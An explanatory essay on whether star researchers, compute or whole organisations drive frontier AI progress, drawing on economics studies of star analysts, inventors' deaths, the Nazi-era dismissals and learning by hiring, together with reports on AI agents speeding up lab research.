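Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that decade. If the two inputs are good substitutes, labs should have responded by using far more compute per employee, and they did. The estimate of σ was 2.58, which means that when wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, labs used about 2.6% more compute per employee.

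But the experiments had also grown, because researchers need some of them to be near the size of the latest models. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, rather than its raw compute. The price of a calculation fell, but the number of calculations in a frontier experiment rose faster, so each experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Labs still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they could not easily replace it with people. In this version, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

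Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption especially weakens the second estimate, because it fixes the number of frontier experiments a lab can run at the same level every year. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job adverts and salary websites. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which changes the result from substitutes to complements.

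The formula also treats all labour as the same, so enough weak researchers always equal one strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implausibly implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's alternative, research consists of many different tasks, and extra labour on some cannot make up for failure on others. This fits the star view better, but only if few other people could do Radford's tasks.

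### Do AI agents make stars more or less valuable?

AI agents, programs that can write code and run experiments for hours with little help, now do much of the work at frontier labs. In August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, according to *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

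Agents greatly increase the supply of research labour. The formula shows why people disagree about whether this makes a star's taste more or less valuable, since the effect depends on σ, which Whitfill and Wu could not estimate precisely. Suppose a star's taste makes each experiment twice as informative, which has the same effect as doubling the lab's compute. With one unit of each input and σ = 0.5, the star raises research effort by 33%. If agents then multiply labour by ten, the star raises it by 83%, because experiments have become the bottleneck. But if σ is 2.58, the same increase in labour reduces the star's contribution from 47% to 17%, because the lab can substitute the abundant labour for experiments.

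Forecasters also disagree about how much faster labour speeds up progress. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that researchers would have to work about five times faster to double the rate of progress. Anthropic's estimate implies closer to 40 times. If each doubling of researchers' speed multiplies the rate of progress by the same factor, one doubling would raise it by about 35% on Redwood Research's guess and 14% on Anthropic's estimate. Both figures suggest that factors other than labour strongly limit progress, which favours people who choose experiments well over people who carry them out quickly.

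However, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further. In an earlier research note, METR (2026) considered possible limits from data, compute and experiments and did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

The clearest sign that agents make some people less valuable is in routine technical knowledge. OpenAI's researchers used to ask colleagues for help with failed experiments through an internal channel and at regular office hours. Traffic on the channel has fallen, and one team has stopped holding office hours. Much of this help probably relied on the tacit knowledge that makes experienced colleagues hard to replace. If an agent can find the fault, a lab depends less on the few people who remember similar failures.

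Agents are also improving at judgment. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude, its AI model, had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and its best in April 2026 won 64%. The test favoured the models because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so it doesn't show that their judgment is better than a typical researcher's, let alone a star's.

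In another experiment, Anthropic gave agents the open AI safety problem of how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and how to score it, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

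Choosing what to work on is still mostly a human job. High-level planning made up very little of agents' output at OpenAI in August 2026, and more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed someone to step in at least once. Epoch AI's staff tested models on the staff's own work, including planning research projects, and *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models met about two-thirds of the requirements. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six newer models met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and struggled to pick out the most important findings, both of which are weaknesses of taste.

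If the ability to direct research remains scarce, agents let the people who have it direct far more work. Researchers already use agents unevenly. According to OpenAI's figures, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent computing a day in August 2026, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth. That gap is consistent with stars gaining the most, but spending doesn't measure output. Someone who runs large batches of tests may use far more agent time than someone who decides the lab's strategy.

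This advantage may not last long. Lifland and colleagues expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless labs deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point when a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The definition compares AI alone with people alone, so it doesn't measure how much a star would still add when working with such systems.

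## The case that teams and organisations decide

People who think organisations decide the course of AI doubt that a researcher's skill is the researcher's own. The first two views both assume it is, though they disagree about how much that skill matters compared with compute. A researcher at a frontier lab relies on colleagues' code, data that other teams cleaned, records of failed experiments, and people who can rescue a stalled training run. Outsiders may credit the best-known researcher for the results, but much of what produced them stays at the lab when that person resigns.

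We can test this by looking at portability, which is how much of a person's performance carries over when they change employers. In the 1960s the economist Gary Becker distinguished general skills, which are useful to many employers, from company-specific skills, which are useful to only one. The more a person's performance depends on company-specific skills, the less portable it is.

### Analysts who changed banks

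The best-known research on portability concerns investment analysts, who study companies and advise investors on which shares to buy. In *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004) followed 1,052 star analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. They defined stars as analysts who appeared in the annual rankings of the magazine *Institutional Investor*, which asks professional money managers to name the most helpful analysts in each industry. Fewer than 5% of analysts made the rankings in 1996.

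Most analysts who change employers stay in New York, cover the same industry and write for the same clients. Groysberg and colleagues found that 85% of the people they interviewed on Wall Street believed an analyst's performance did not depend on the bank.

But 46% of the star analysts who changed firms did poorly in the following year. Performance fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later. *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) found that the decline depended on which firm the analysts joined. The shares of moves below come from Groysberg and colleagues, who separated the six largest banks from the rest because those six gave their staff far more resources.

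| Type of move | Share of moves | Change in performance |
|---|---|---|
| From one of the six largest banks to a smaller one | About 25% | Largest fall |
| Between banks with similar capabilities | 57% | Fall lasting two years |
| From a smaller bank to one of the six largest | 18% | No significant fall |

Analysts who took teammates with them also showed no significant decline. One analyst who left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank said it took three days to get information from a company that an assistant at Merrill could have obtained in under an hour, and that the new bank lacked the industry data Merrill kept on hand.

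Analysts choose when to move, so those who moved may already have been past their best. If so, they would have declined anyway, and comparing them with stars who stayed would not reveal this. Investors seem to suspect that stars leave near their peak, since a bank's share price fell by 0.74% on average when it announced that it had hired one. However, an analyst who is past their best should decline at any bank, with or without teammates, so the exceptions are good evidence that employers and colleagues matter. They are not proof, because the largest banks may have been better at spotting who was still improving, and colleagues may follow only people they expect to succeed.

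Money managers ranked analysts on accessibility and service as well as on stock picks and earnings forecasts, so some of the fall in rankings may come from weaker support staff rather than worse judgment. Analysts who moved up to one of the largest banks did no better than before. If the bank were the main source of their success, they should have improved, unless the difficulty of learning a new system cancelled out the gain.

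### Receivers and punters

In a later study, which MIT's *Star Power* summarises, Groysberg, Lex Sant and Robin Abrahams compared star American football players in two positions. A wide receiver runs a planned route and catches a teammate's throw, so both players need the same sense of timing and distance. A punter kicks the ball as far as possible and usually practises alone.

Receivers who changed teams caught fewer passes, gained fewer yards and scored fewer touchdowns than receivers who stayed. Their performance stabilised after a year, which suggests they had learned to work with their new teammates. Punters who moved did as well as those who stayed. Punters also moved more often, with yearly turnover of 19.4% compared with 8.3% for receivers, perhaps because receivers and their employers know that moving hurts a receiver's performance.

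This comparison partly answers the objection about timing. If teams let players go when they were past their best, punters who moved should have declined too. But receivers depend more on speed, which fades with age, so a team may have better reason to expect a decline when it lets a receiver go.

### What a star's arrival does to existing staff

Hiring a star can also hurt the performance of the people already there. *Starstruck* (Prato and Ferraro, 2018) examined analysts whose banks hired a star, and argued that high-status newcomers take more resources from their colleagues than they give back in knowledge. According to IESE (2018), the business school where Ferraro works, the study covered moves between 1996 and 2007 and measured performance by the returns on analysts' stock recommendations. Existing analysts did worse after a star arrived, especially when the newcomer's status was higher.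 Existing analysts with high status suffered less, probably because they could defend their share of the resources.

Agrawal and colleagues found something similar in biology departments, where scientists outside the star's area did relatively worse. But stars differ in how they treat colleagues. The Economist's *Are superstars as good when they move jobs?* cites research on American biotechnology firms by Rebecca Kehoe and Daniel Tzabbar, who found that collaborative stars made their peers more productive.

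At a frontier lab, compute is the resource a star is most likely to take from colleagues. If a lab promises a new recruit a tenth of its research chips, everyone else can run fewer experiments and will probably discover less. The lab may still gain overall if the recruit's experiments are better than the ones they replace, so a fall in colleagues' output doesn't show that the hire was a mistake.

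### Team-specific capital

Team-specific capital is the skill, experience and knowledge that are useful only within a particular working relationship. For example, two researchers who have worked together for years may know which of each other's hunches to trust. Neither can use that knowledge when working with someone else, even at the same company.

Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, measured its value by studying what happened to American inventors when someone they had patented with died young. They found 4,714 inventors who had died at or before the age of 60, and matched each to a living inventor with the same year of birth and the same number of patent applications. They then compared the co-inventors of the two groups:

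effect = (D_after − D_before) − (L_after − L_before)

D is the average outcome for co-inventors of those who died, and L is the average for co-inventors of the living matches. Subtracting the change in L removes whatever would have happened anyway, such as the usual change in earnings with age. Unlike a job move, an early death is rarely something that either inventor chose or planned for, so this design avoids most of the problems with the analyst study.

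Eight years after an inventor died, the surviving co-inventors earned 4% less than they otherwise would have. Their patent output, weighted by how often later patents cited it, was 15% lower. The gap widened gradually, partly because inventions take years and earlier joint projects were still producing results.

Several further results suggest that the survivors had lost a working relationship, rather than a source of ideas or a pillar of the firm:

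- Other inventors at the same firm who had never patented with the person who died suffered no loss. They even produced slightly more patents, perhaps because promotions and resources became available.
- The losses were larger when the two inventors had worked together for longer or more recently.
- Survivors' total patents fell by about 9%, but the patents they produced without the person who died fell by only about 3%.

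Jaravel and colleagues also found that the value of a partnership grew with experience and did not come mainly from the partners' initial fit. A surviving partner therefore could not replace it simply by finding another talented person.

The results support part of the organisation view. Inventors depend on particular collaborators, but those collaborators need not share an employer. When an inventor died, the loss to a collaborator was about as large if one of them had worked at a university and the other at a company. The firm's other inventors carried on as before, as we would expect if organisations can absorb the loss of one person. But the typical inventor who died had made only two or three patent applications. Losses were much larger when the person who died was in the top 2% by citations, so the average is weak evidence of whether a lab could absorb the loss of a star.

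Experience working together also matters outside invention. Chen (2021), in *Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance*, studied two heart procedures and measured how much the doctor who performed the procedure had previously worked with the doctors who cared for the patient in hospital. A one-standard-deviation increase in this shared experience cut deaths within 30 days by 10–14%.

### Do inventors or firms explain more?

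*Are Inventors or Firms the Engines of Innovation?* (Bhaskarabhatla, Cabral and colleagues, 2021) provides the most direct evidence against the organisation view. Using 37 years of American patents, the researchers estimated that inventors' abilities were 5–10 times as important as firms' capabilities in explaining why some inventors produce more than others. The data covered more than 700,000 inventors at 2,500 listed companies, according to NYU Stern, where two of the researchers work.

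To separate people from their employers, economists follow those who move. The simplest version of the method uses this equation:

y = α + ψ + ε

Here y is an inventor's output in a given year. The inventor effect α stays with the person, the firm effect ψ applies to everyone at the firm, and ε covers luck and anything else. Suppose Ana produces four patents a year at firm A and three after moving to firm B. Her α has not changed, so A's ψ must be one patent higher than B's. If Ben produces five a year at B, his α is two patents higher than Ana's, and we would expect him to produce six at A. If nobody moved between the two firms, we couldn't tell whether A makes its inventors more productive or simply employs better ones. Once the method estimates every α and ψ, researchers can compare how widely each varies.

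The method works only if moves are unrelated to other changes in output. If Ana leaves after an unusually bad year, her output will probably recover wherever she goes, and B will wrongly get the credit. Harhoff, Heller and Momtaz (2024) found in *Inventor Returns and Mobility* that German inventors are more likely to move just before a patent is filed than shortly afterwards, so a new employer may also get credit for work an inventor did at the old one.

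The equation also assumes that a firm helps every inventor equally. Suppose firm A is good for chemists and firm B is good for programmers. A programmer who moves from A to B gains one patent a year, and a chemist who moves from B to A also gains one. Averaging over the two moves, the method estimates no difference between the firms, even though both people became more productive because they changed employer. When people move to places that suit them, this method can badly understate how much employers matter.

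Firms facing strong competition also employ more productive inventors, according to *Economic Growth when Knowledge is Concentrated* (Guccione and Roldan-Blanco, 2026). That alone does not bias the estimates, because each inventor's α stays with them when they change firms. But if the best inventors also work at the best firms, some of the variation in output comes from that pairing and cannot be clearly divided between inventor and firm.

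Even if the estimate is right, teams could still play a large role. If Ana always works with the same two people and they move with her, her α includes the value of their partnership. The estimate also measures differences between firms, not how much inventors need them. If all 2,500 companies had equally good laboratories, ψ would explain none of the variation, even though few inventors could produce much without a laboratory.

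The balance also varies by occupation. Groysberg and colleagues cite research on 2,086 mutual fund managers that attributed 30% of a fund's performance to the manager and 70% to the institution. The patent study is strong evidence that inventors are not interchangeable. But a patent often has only two or three inventors, whereas a frontier model is the work of many teams, so the ratio of 5–10 to one may not hold in AI.

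### Which parts of AI research are portable?

No study has measured how much frontier researchers lose by moving, so any comparison with football players is informed guesswork.

When researchers change labs, the work they can most easily continue is what needs only a few chips and public tools, such as deriving a new training method and showing that it works on a small model. General skills in mathematics and programming should also transfer. A large training run depends more on the particular lab, including its own software and data, how its chips are connected, and whether other teams finish their parts in time. A researcher who knows from long experience which warning signs to ignore on one lab's system may misjudge the same signs on another.

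Research taste probably belongs partly to the researcher and partly to the lab. A researcher who has seen a thousand experiments remembers the general lessons and can apply them elsewhere. But the detailed results stay in the old lab's records, and some of the lessons may hold only for that lab's data and methods. Researchers also need new results to keep their judgement good, so it may get worse at a lab that can run fewer experiments.

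For this reason, a researcher who moves from a lab with plenty of compute to one with little is likely to perform worse, like an analyst who leaves one of the six largest banks for a smaller one. The Economist notes that hiring stars may make more sense in AI than elsewhere, because the latest knowledge is so valuable and there are fewer existing staff to upset. But it considers heavy spending on stars a gamble for a company trying to catch up, since stars do best when they join stronger firms.

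Frequent moves could also harm the field. If researchers need two years to recover from a move, as analysts did when they moved between similar banks, someone who changes labs every eighteen months would never recover. AI agents may shorten this period by explaining unfamiliar code, but working relationships would still take time to build.

### Hiring the whole team

If a star's performance depends partly on working relationships, an employer can get more of that performance by hiring the star's colleagues too. That may be one reason Google hired part of Character.ai's team along with Noam Shazeer.

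Besides the analysts who moved with teammates, the best evidence comes from bankruptcies, which push people to move even if they hadn't planned to. In *Teams and Bankruptcy*, Baghai, Silva and Ye found that American inventors who depended on their teams produced fewer and less influential patents after their employer went bankrupt. But people who had worked together often moved to the same new firm, and team inventors who moved together became more productive. Employers may have picked the most promising teams, so moving together may not explain all of the improvement.

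Hiring a whole team does not always work. When the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert collapsed in 1990, the head of its share-trading business took 70 colleagues to County NatWest, a British-owned firm trying to expand in America. Most left within two years because they could not rebuild their business there. Barclays' investment bank hired 40 analysts and salespeople from Drexel and soon abandoned the effort. These teams kept their relationships but lost Drexel's systems and reputation. An AI team that moves together would likewise need chips, data and software, so it should do best at a lab that already has plenty of all three.

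Where people go therefore matters as well as how many leave. If five close collaborators resign, their old lab loses the same five people whether they join one rival or scatter among five. But a rival gains their team-specific capital only if they join it together.

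## What is lost when a star dies or is dismissed

Sudden deaths and political purges are the mobility shocks that show most clearly what a star contributes. The timing of a heart attack has little to do with whether a laboratory is running out of ideas, and the Nazi government dismissed German professors in 1933 because of their ancestry or politics, regardless of the quality of their research. Economists call such events natural experiments because something unrelated to the work determines who loses a colleague, as random assignment would in a real experiment.

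A fair comparison also requires that the event affect the people left behind only through the star's absence. Deaths and purges don't quite meet this condition, because colleagues grieve after a death, and the Nazis changed universities in many ways besides dismissing staff. Researchers can partly address this by checking whether the losses fade, as grief usually does, and by comparing departments that lost professors with others under the same regime that lost none.

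### What collaborators lose

The inventors in the patent study of early deaths were mostly not stars. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) used a similar design to study stars. It started with 10,349 elite American life scientists, about 5% of the field, chosen for their grants, citations, patents or honours. Of these, 112 died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. The average star had published 139 papers and had 47 coauthors on the faculty of American medical schools.

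That gave 5,267 collaborators. For 96% of them, the team found a match, someone of similar career age and past output who had worked about as often and as recently with a comparable star who did not die. They then estimated this equation:

ln E(y) = β × after + age + year + pair

E(y) is a collaborator's expected yearly output, with papers weighted by how often their journals are cited. "After" is 1 from the year after the star's death and 0 otherwise. The remaining terms control for career stage, publishing trends, and fixed differences between collaborator-star pairs. The estimate of β was −0.086. Since e^−0.086 is about 0.918, collaborators' output fell by about 8%. Excluding papers written with the star, which had to stop, it fell by about 5%.

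The loss grew gradually, becoming statistically clear only three or four years after the death, and collaborators showed no sign of recovering. Grief would probably have done the most harm at the start. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that collaborators took time to use up the star's last ideas, and that some felt the loss only when they next applied for a grant. When the team gave the comparison group made-up dates of death, the effect disappeared, as expected.

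Most of these people were not in the middle of a project with the star. Half had written only one paper together, and on average the last joint paper was nine years old. A team struggling to replace a missing member therefore can't explain most of the loss. The study's coefficients give a better idea of who lost most:

| Group of collaborators | Change in their output | Change for all others |
|---|---|---|
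| Worked on topics closest to the star's (top quarter) | −17% | −6% |
| Had worked with one of the most cited stars (top quarter) | −11% | −3% |
| Worked at the same institution as the star | −5% | −9% |
| Had shared only papers on which both were minor authors | +1% | −9% |

Only the gap for similar topics is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The gaps for the most cited stars and for minor authors are significant at the looser 10% level, and the gap for location is not significant at either. The results suggest that collaborators lost a source of ideas in their own area, wherever they worked. But universities may have compensated the star's local colleagues, for example with extra laboratory space, which would hide a local loss.

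Collaborators did not suffer a significantly larger decline when the star had ties to the panels that award federal grants, or controlled unusually large grants. This suggests that losing a famous scientist's help in getting money and jobs was not the main reason for the decline. However, Azoulay and colleagues could not rule out that stars had influenced journal editors on their collaborators' behalf.

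If a star has 50 collaborators and each loses 5–8% of their output, the combined loss equals the whole output of 2.5 to 4 average collaborators. The stars had published about 140 papers each when they died, and the collaborators 88, so a star produced about as much as 1.6 collaborators. The indirect loss is therefore larger than the direct one, even on the lower figure, which avoids counting joint papers twice. This comparison is rough, because the stars had longer careers and because a paper that two collaborators would have written together counts as a loss for both.

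The usual measures miss more than half of what a star contributes, which supports the star view. But collaborators who lost a star still produced at least 92% of what they otherwise would have, which supports the sceptics. The first finding matters more for judging the star's value, and the second for judging whether the field can carry on.

### What happens to the field

If collaborators fail to write a paper, somebody else may write it or something better, so Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) followed whole subfields in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* The title refers to the physicist Max Planck's remark that new scientific truths win because their opponents eventually die.

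"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" examines 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, some suddenly and some after an illness. For each paper from a star's laboratory in the last five years of the star's life, a computer program found other papers on similar topics by comparing keywords, titles and abstracts. Each group of papers counted as a subfield, which gave 3,076 subfields with an average of 76 papers each at the time of death. The study compares them with 31,142 subfields built the same way around stars who were still alive.

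After a star died, the star's collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while people who had never written with the star published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11 of every 100 papers, so their decline removed roughly two papers per 100, while non-collaborators added between seven and eight. The subfield therefore grew by about 5%, though this increase could be due to chance. The count leaves out the star's own papers, so it measures how other people responded rather than whether the subfield was better off.

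The extra papers were unusually influential. Non-collaborators published about 38% more papers in the top 1% of all biomedical papers by citations, and slightly fewer in the bottom quarter. They may have had better ideas, but some of their citations might have gone to the star's next papers if the star had lived, so the 38% probably overstates how much better the work was.

Most of the growth came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before, rather than from the star's established rivals. They worked on its main problems but brought in ideas from elsewhere. Papers that cited nothing from within the subfield increased by about 14%, while papers that cited earlier work in it did not increase. The newcomers also drew on more recent research, but they generally did not overturn the subfield's existing beliefs.

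These results suggest that a star influences the direction of research as well as its speed. After a star died, the number of papers did not fall, but different people wrote them and drew on different sources. If the star had affected only speed, there should have been fewer papers of much the same kind. Some approaches had apparently been available in neighbouring fields all along, but nobody applied them until the star died.

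Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders stayed away because they did not want to challenge a dominant figure. Stars do not seem to have kept them out by controlling money or journals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 stars sat on the panels that review federal grant applications, and another three edited journals. Consistent with the authors' explanation, non-collaborators' output rose by about 13% after the death of a star in the more cited half, and by about 4% otherwise. Newcomers were less common where many of the star's collaborators sat on grant panels, so a star's circle may protect an approach after the star has gone. These comparisons between subfields are only correlations, since well-connected subfields may differ in other ways.

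Fields are not necessarily better off without stars. In a working paper with the same title, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015) argue that stars tend to keep their dominant position "a bit too long", but doubt that they hold science back overall. Many of the newcomers went on to become stars themselves. The studies measure what happens when a star stops working, and by then the field has already benefited from the star's discoveries for decades.

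### Colleagues, students and departments in Nazi Germany

On 7 April 1933, the Nazi government passed a law to remove Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included most university professors. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) found that about 18% of mathematics professors lost their posts in 1933 and 1934, including John von Neumann and Richard Courant. Göttingen, one of the two leading centres of mathematics in Germany, lost more than half of its mathematicians, while some departments lost none. Most of the empty posts could not be filled straight away.

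The economist Fabian Waldinger has used these dismissals to study separately what happened to colleagues, students and departments. In *Peer effects in science* (2012), he followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. He found no evidence that colleagues who stayed became less productive when good scientists left their department, even when those who left were outstanding.

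In an earlier version of the study, however, Waldinger (2008) found that losing a co-author of average quality reduced a scientist's output by 12.5% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. This fits the American evidence that sharing ideas with a star matters more than sharing a building. The German losses were larger, perhaps because scientists in the 1930s had fewer co-authors, so each one mattered more.

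Doctoral students suffered badly. They depended on professors in their own department, and most of the dismissed professors soon left Germany and could no longer supervise them. Waldinger measured a department's quality by how often other researchers cited its professors, and used the dismissals to estimate how much that quality mattered. A department one standard deviation better raised a student's chance of:

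- publishing their dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points;
- becoming a full professor by 10 points;
- ever receiving a citation by 16 points.

It also added 6.3 citations over the student's lifetime, compared with an average of about 11. Established professors could rely on contacts elsewhere, which most students did not yet have. If the same is true in AI, the next few years of doctoral students may lose the most at the university when a professor leaves for a frontier lab, and their loss will not appear in colleagues' publication records.

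Departments also lost a great deal, even though the remaining professors individually did not. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) compared the dismissals with the Allied bombing of German universities. Losing 10% of a department's scientists reduced its output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the loss persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its physical facilities reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department later recovered.

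The results for colleagues and departments are compatible. When a department loses its best people, it loses their papers too, so its output falls even if everyone else works as well as before. Output then stays low if the department cannot hire people as good. Waldinger found that dismissing stars did much more damage than dismissing other scientists, because stars are key to attracting other successful scientists. The evidence from evolutionary biology, where the main gain from hiring a star came from later recruits, suggests the same.

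So for a university in the 1930s, people were harder to replace than buildings. But a tenth of the staff and a tenth of the buildings may have cost very different amounts, so this does not mean that the staff were worth four times as much. More importantly, a bombed lecture hall is not much like a destroyed instrument. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (2021) describes a study of 111 fires, floods and explosions at research institutions. Scientists who lost specialised equipment published substantially less, and their output did not recover. Other researchers also cited the affected scientists' later work less.

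### How far this applies to frontier labs

Nobody has done a comparable study of frontier labs, and the academic estimates would not apply directly to them. Several differences between academia and frontier labs make the loss of an AI researcher larger or smaller, and some increase the loss to the lab while reducing the loss to the field, or the reverse.

When a researcher dies, no rival gains anything. Most AI researchers who leave a lab join another, so the academic estimates are too high for the field as a whole and too low for the gap between labs. Suppose two equal labs would each progress 5% faster with a certain star. If the star retires from the first lab, that lab's progress, and so its contribution to the field, falls by about 5%. If the star instead joins the second lab and does equally well there, the first lab loses 5% and the second gains 5%, so the gap between them grows by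 about 10% while the total stays the same. The star may do worse after moving, in which case the rival gains less than the old lab loses. The German dismissals were more like job moves than deaths, since many of the professors continued their research abroad. Waldinger's estimates therefore measure losses to German departments and are a poor guide to how much the world lost.

The academics also published openly, so after a star died, collaborators could still read everything the star had written. A frontier lab likewise keeps a departing researcher's code and documents, but people who write mainly for close colleagues may explain less than people who write for strangers. If so, the lab loses more than a university would. Secrecy makes the loss smaller outside the lab. About 88% of the dead stars' collaborators worked at other institutions, whereas researchers at rival labs can't depend on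 a star's latest ideas if they never hear them.

Frontier teams are larger than most teams in biology, so a lab is more likely to have someone who can take over a star's work, and each colleague should lose less output. But more colleagues may depend on the star, especially if the star sets the direction for a whole training run, so the total loss could be larger or smaller than in biology. If 1,000 researchers each lose 0.5% of their output, the total loss equals the output of five researchers, which is more than the highest estimate for the star with 50 collaborators.

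The role of equipment is harder to judge. Azoulay and colleagues noted that their findings about collaborators might not hold where progress depends more on expensive equipment, and they advised against applying their later findings about subfields to "big science" such as particle physics. Most of a star biologist's collaborators worked elsewhere and could not simply take over the star's laboratory. At an AI lab, colleagues can start using the star's share of the chips the next day. If compute is the bottleneck, the lab loses only the difference in value between the star's experiments and the ones that replace them. The academic estimates would then be too high, except for a star whose main skill is choosing experiments.

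For the same reason, the German comparison between people and buildings probably understates how much AI research depends on physical capital. Researchers who lost a tenth of their chips would be more like the scientists whose instruments burned than like mathematicians who had to change offices. Chips are standard products, though, so if a lab could find more for sale, it could replace them more easily than a unique instrument.

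The loss is probably smaller in AI because the field moves quickly. The collaborators' decline took three or four years to become clear, and by then an AI star's favourite method may be out of date. But the eminence of AI's stars makes the loss larger. The 10,349 elite life scientists were the top 5% of their field, whereas the AI researchers with the largest pay packages are a far smaller group, and collaborators of the most cited biologists appeared to lose more. On balance, it is reasonable to expect that losing one typical star would slow a frontier lab by a few percent, and the field by less, but this estimate is uncertain enough that a few exceptional people could easily matter several times as much.

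Stars may have more influence over the direction of research at an AI lab than they did in biology. The star biologists who died had rarely controlled anyone else's funding, and outsiders had stayed out of their fields mainly out of deference. A research leader at an AI lab can refuse to give a project any chips. Someone with a different idea then has to persuade that leader, wait for them to leave, or take the idea to another lab. This may delay the idea by only a few months if research leaders at other labs have different tastes, but by much longer if they all came from the same few teams and share the same assumptions.

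## What firms and labs gain by hiring AI researchers

A lab that hires a researcher gets the work that person does there. Its other staff may also learn new things from the recruit, which economists call learning by hiring. When the recruit resigns, the lab keeps their methods only if colleagues have learned them.

### Who uses a recruit's ideas

Patents help to answer this, because each one cites the earlier patents it builds on. Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-Hiring*, studied the patents of engineers who moved from American firms to foreign ones. Hiring was more likely to transfer knowledge when:

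- the new employer depended less on its own past work;
- the engineer's expertise was far from what the firm already knew;
- the engineer worked outside the firm's core technologies.

Frontier labs, by contrast, often hire from rivals that use similar methods and put the recruits to work on their main models. If the same conditions hold in AI, an established lab should learn less from such a hire than a new lab or one that is starting over.

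Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, worked out who was using the recruits' ideas. They took 3,976 patents filed between 1981 and 1990 by a lone inventor who later joined another firm. They paired each with a patent from the same year and technical field whose inventor stayed put, then counted how often the recruit's new employer cited each patent per year:

| | Before the move | After the move |
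|---|---|---|
| Recruits' patents | 0.0140 | 0.0396 |
| Comparison patents | 0.0051 | 0.0061 |

The numbers are small because they count citations from one firm to one patent in one year. Citations rose by 0.0256 for the recruits' patents and by 0.0010 for the comparison patents, so the move appears to have added 0.0246. A fuller calculation gave 0.0283, which is 202% of the rate before the move. The later journal version, *Recruiting for Ideas* (2011), reported a 219% increase.

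As the "before" column shows, firms already cited their future recruits' patents almost three times as often as the comparison patents, because they tend to hire people whose work they already use. Comparing only the years after the move would therefore have overstated the effect of hiring, suggesting an increase of 484%.

In a smaller, more closely matched sample, hiring added 0.0296 citations a year. Recruits citing their own old patents in new ones made up 0.0129 of that, or 44%. Roughly another fifth came from people who had collaborated with them, and only a third from everyone else at the firm. The recruits' share persisted, although Singh and Agrawal had expected it to shrink as the knowledge spread.

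A firm that loses a recruit may therefore lose nearly half of the benefit at once. That strengthens the recruit's position in pay negotiations and may be another reason star researchers earn so much. But people also cite their own work out of habit, so 44% may be too high. The total increase may also overstate the effect of hiring, since a firm that enters a new field might both hire an expert and start citing that expert's patents because it is entering the field. Singh and Agrawal found no rise in citations just before the recruit moved in the closely matched sample, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

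How much colleagues learn from a new hire also depends on who they are and how they work. *Learning by hiring*, a study of 94 American chemical engineering departments, found that a new arrival helped recently hired scientists more than long-serving ones. Departments whose members often worked together also gained more. Esade's *Why hiring new talent doesn't always bring new knowledge* describes related research on firms whose working methods fit together closely. Their employees may be reluctant to adopt a newcomer's methods because changing one would disrupt the others.

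The old employer may also learn from the new one. *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?* found that semiconductor firms that lost employees became more likely to cite the patents of the firms that hired those employees. Former colleagues presumably stay in touch, or at least pay attention to each other's work. A hire therefore gives the new employer less of an advantage than it would if only the new employer learned from it.

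### Firms that hire AI specialists

Three recent studies test whether companies do better after hiring people with AI skills. They cover publicly traded companies, so they leave out OpenAI and Anthropic. They are mostly about banks, manufacturers and software firms that use AI, rather than labs trying to build the best model.

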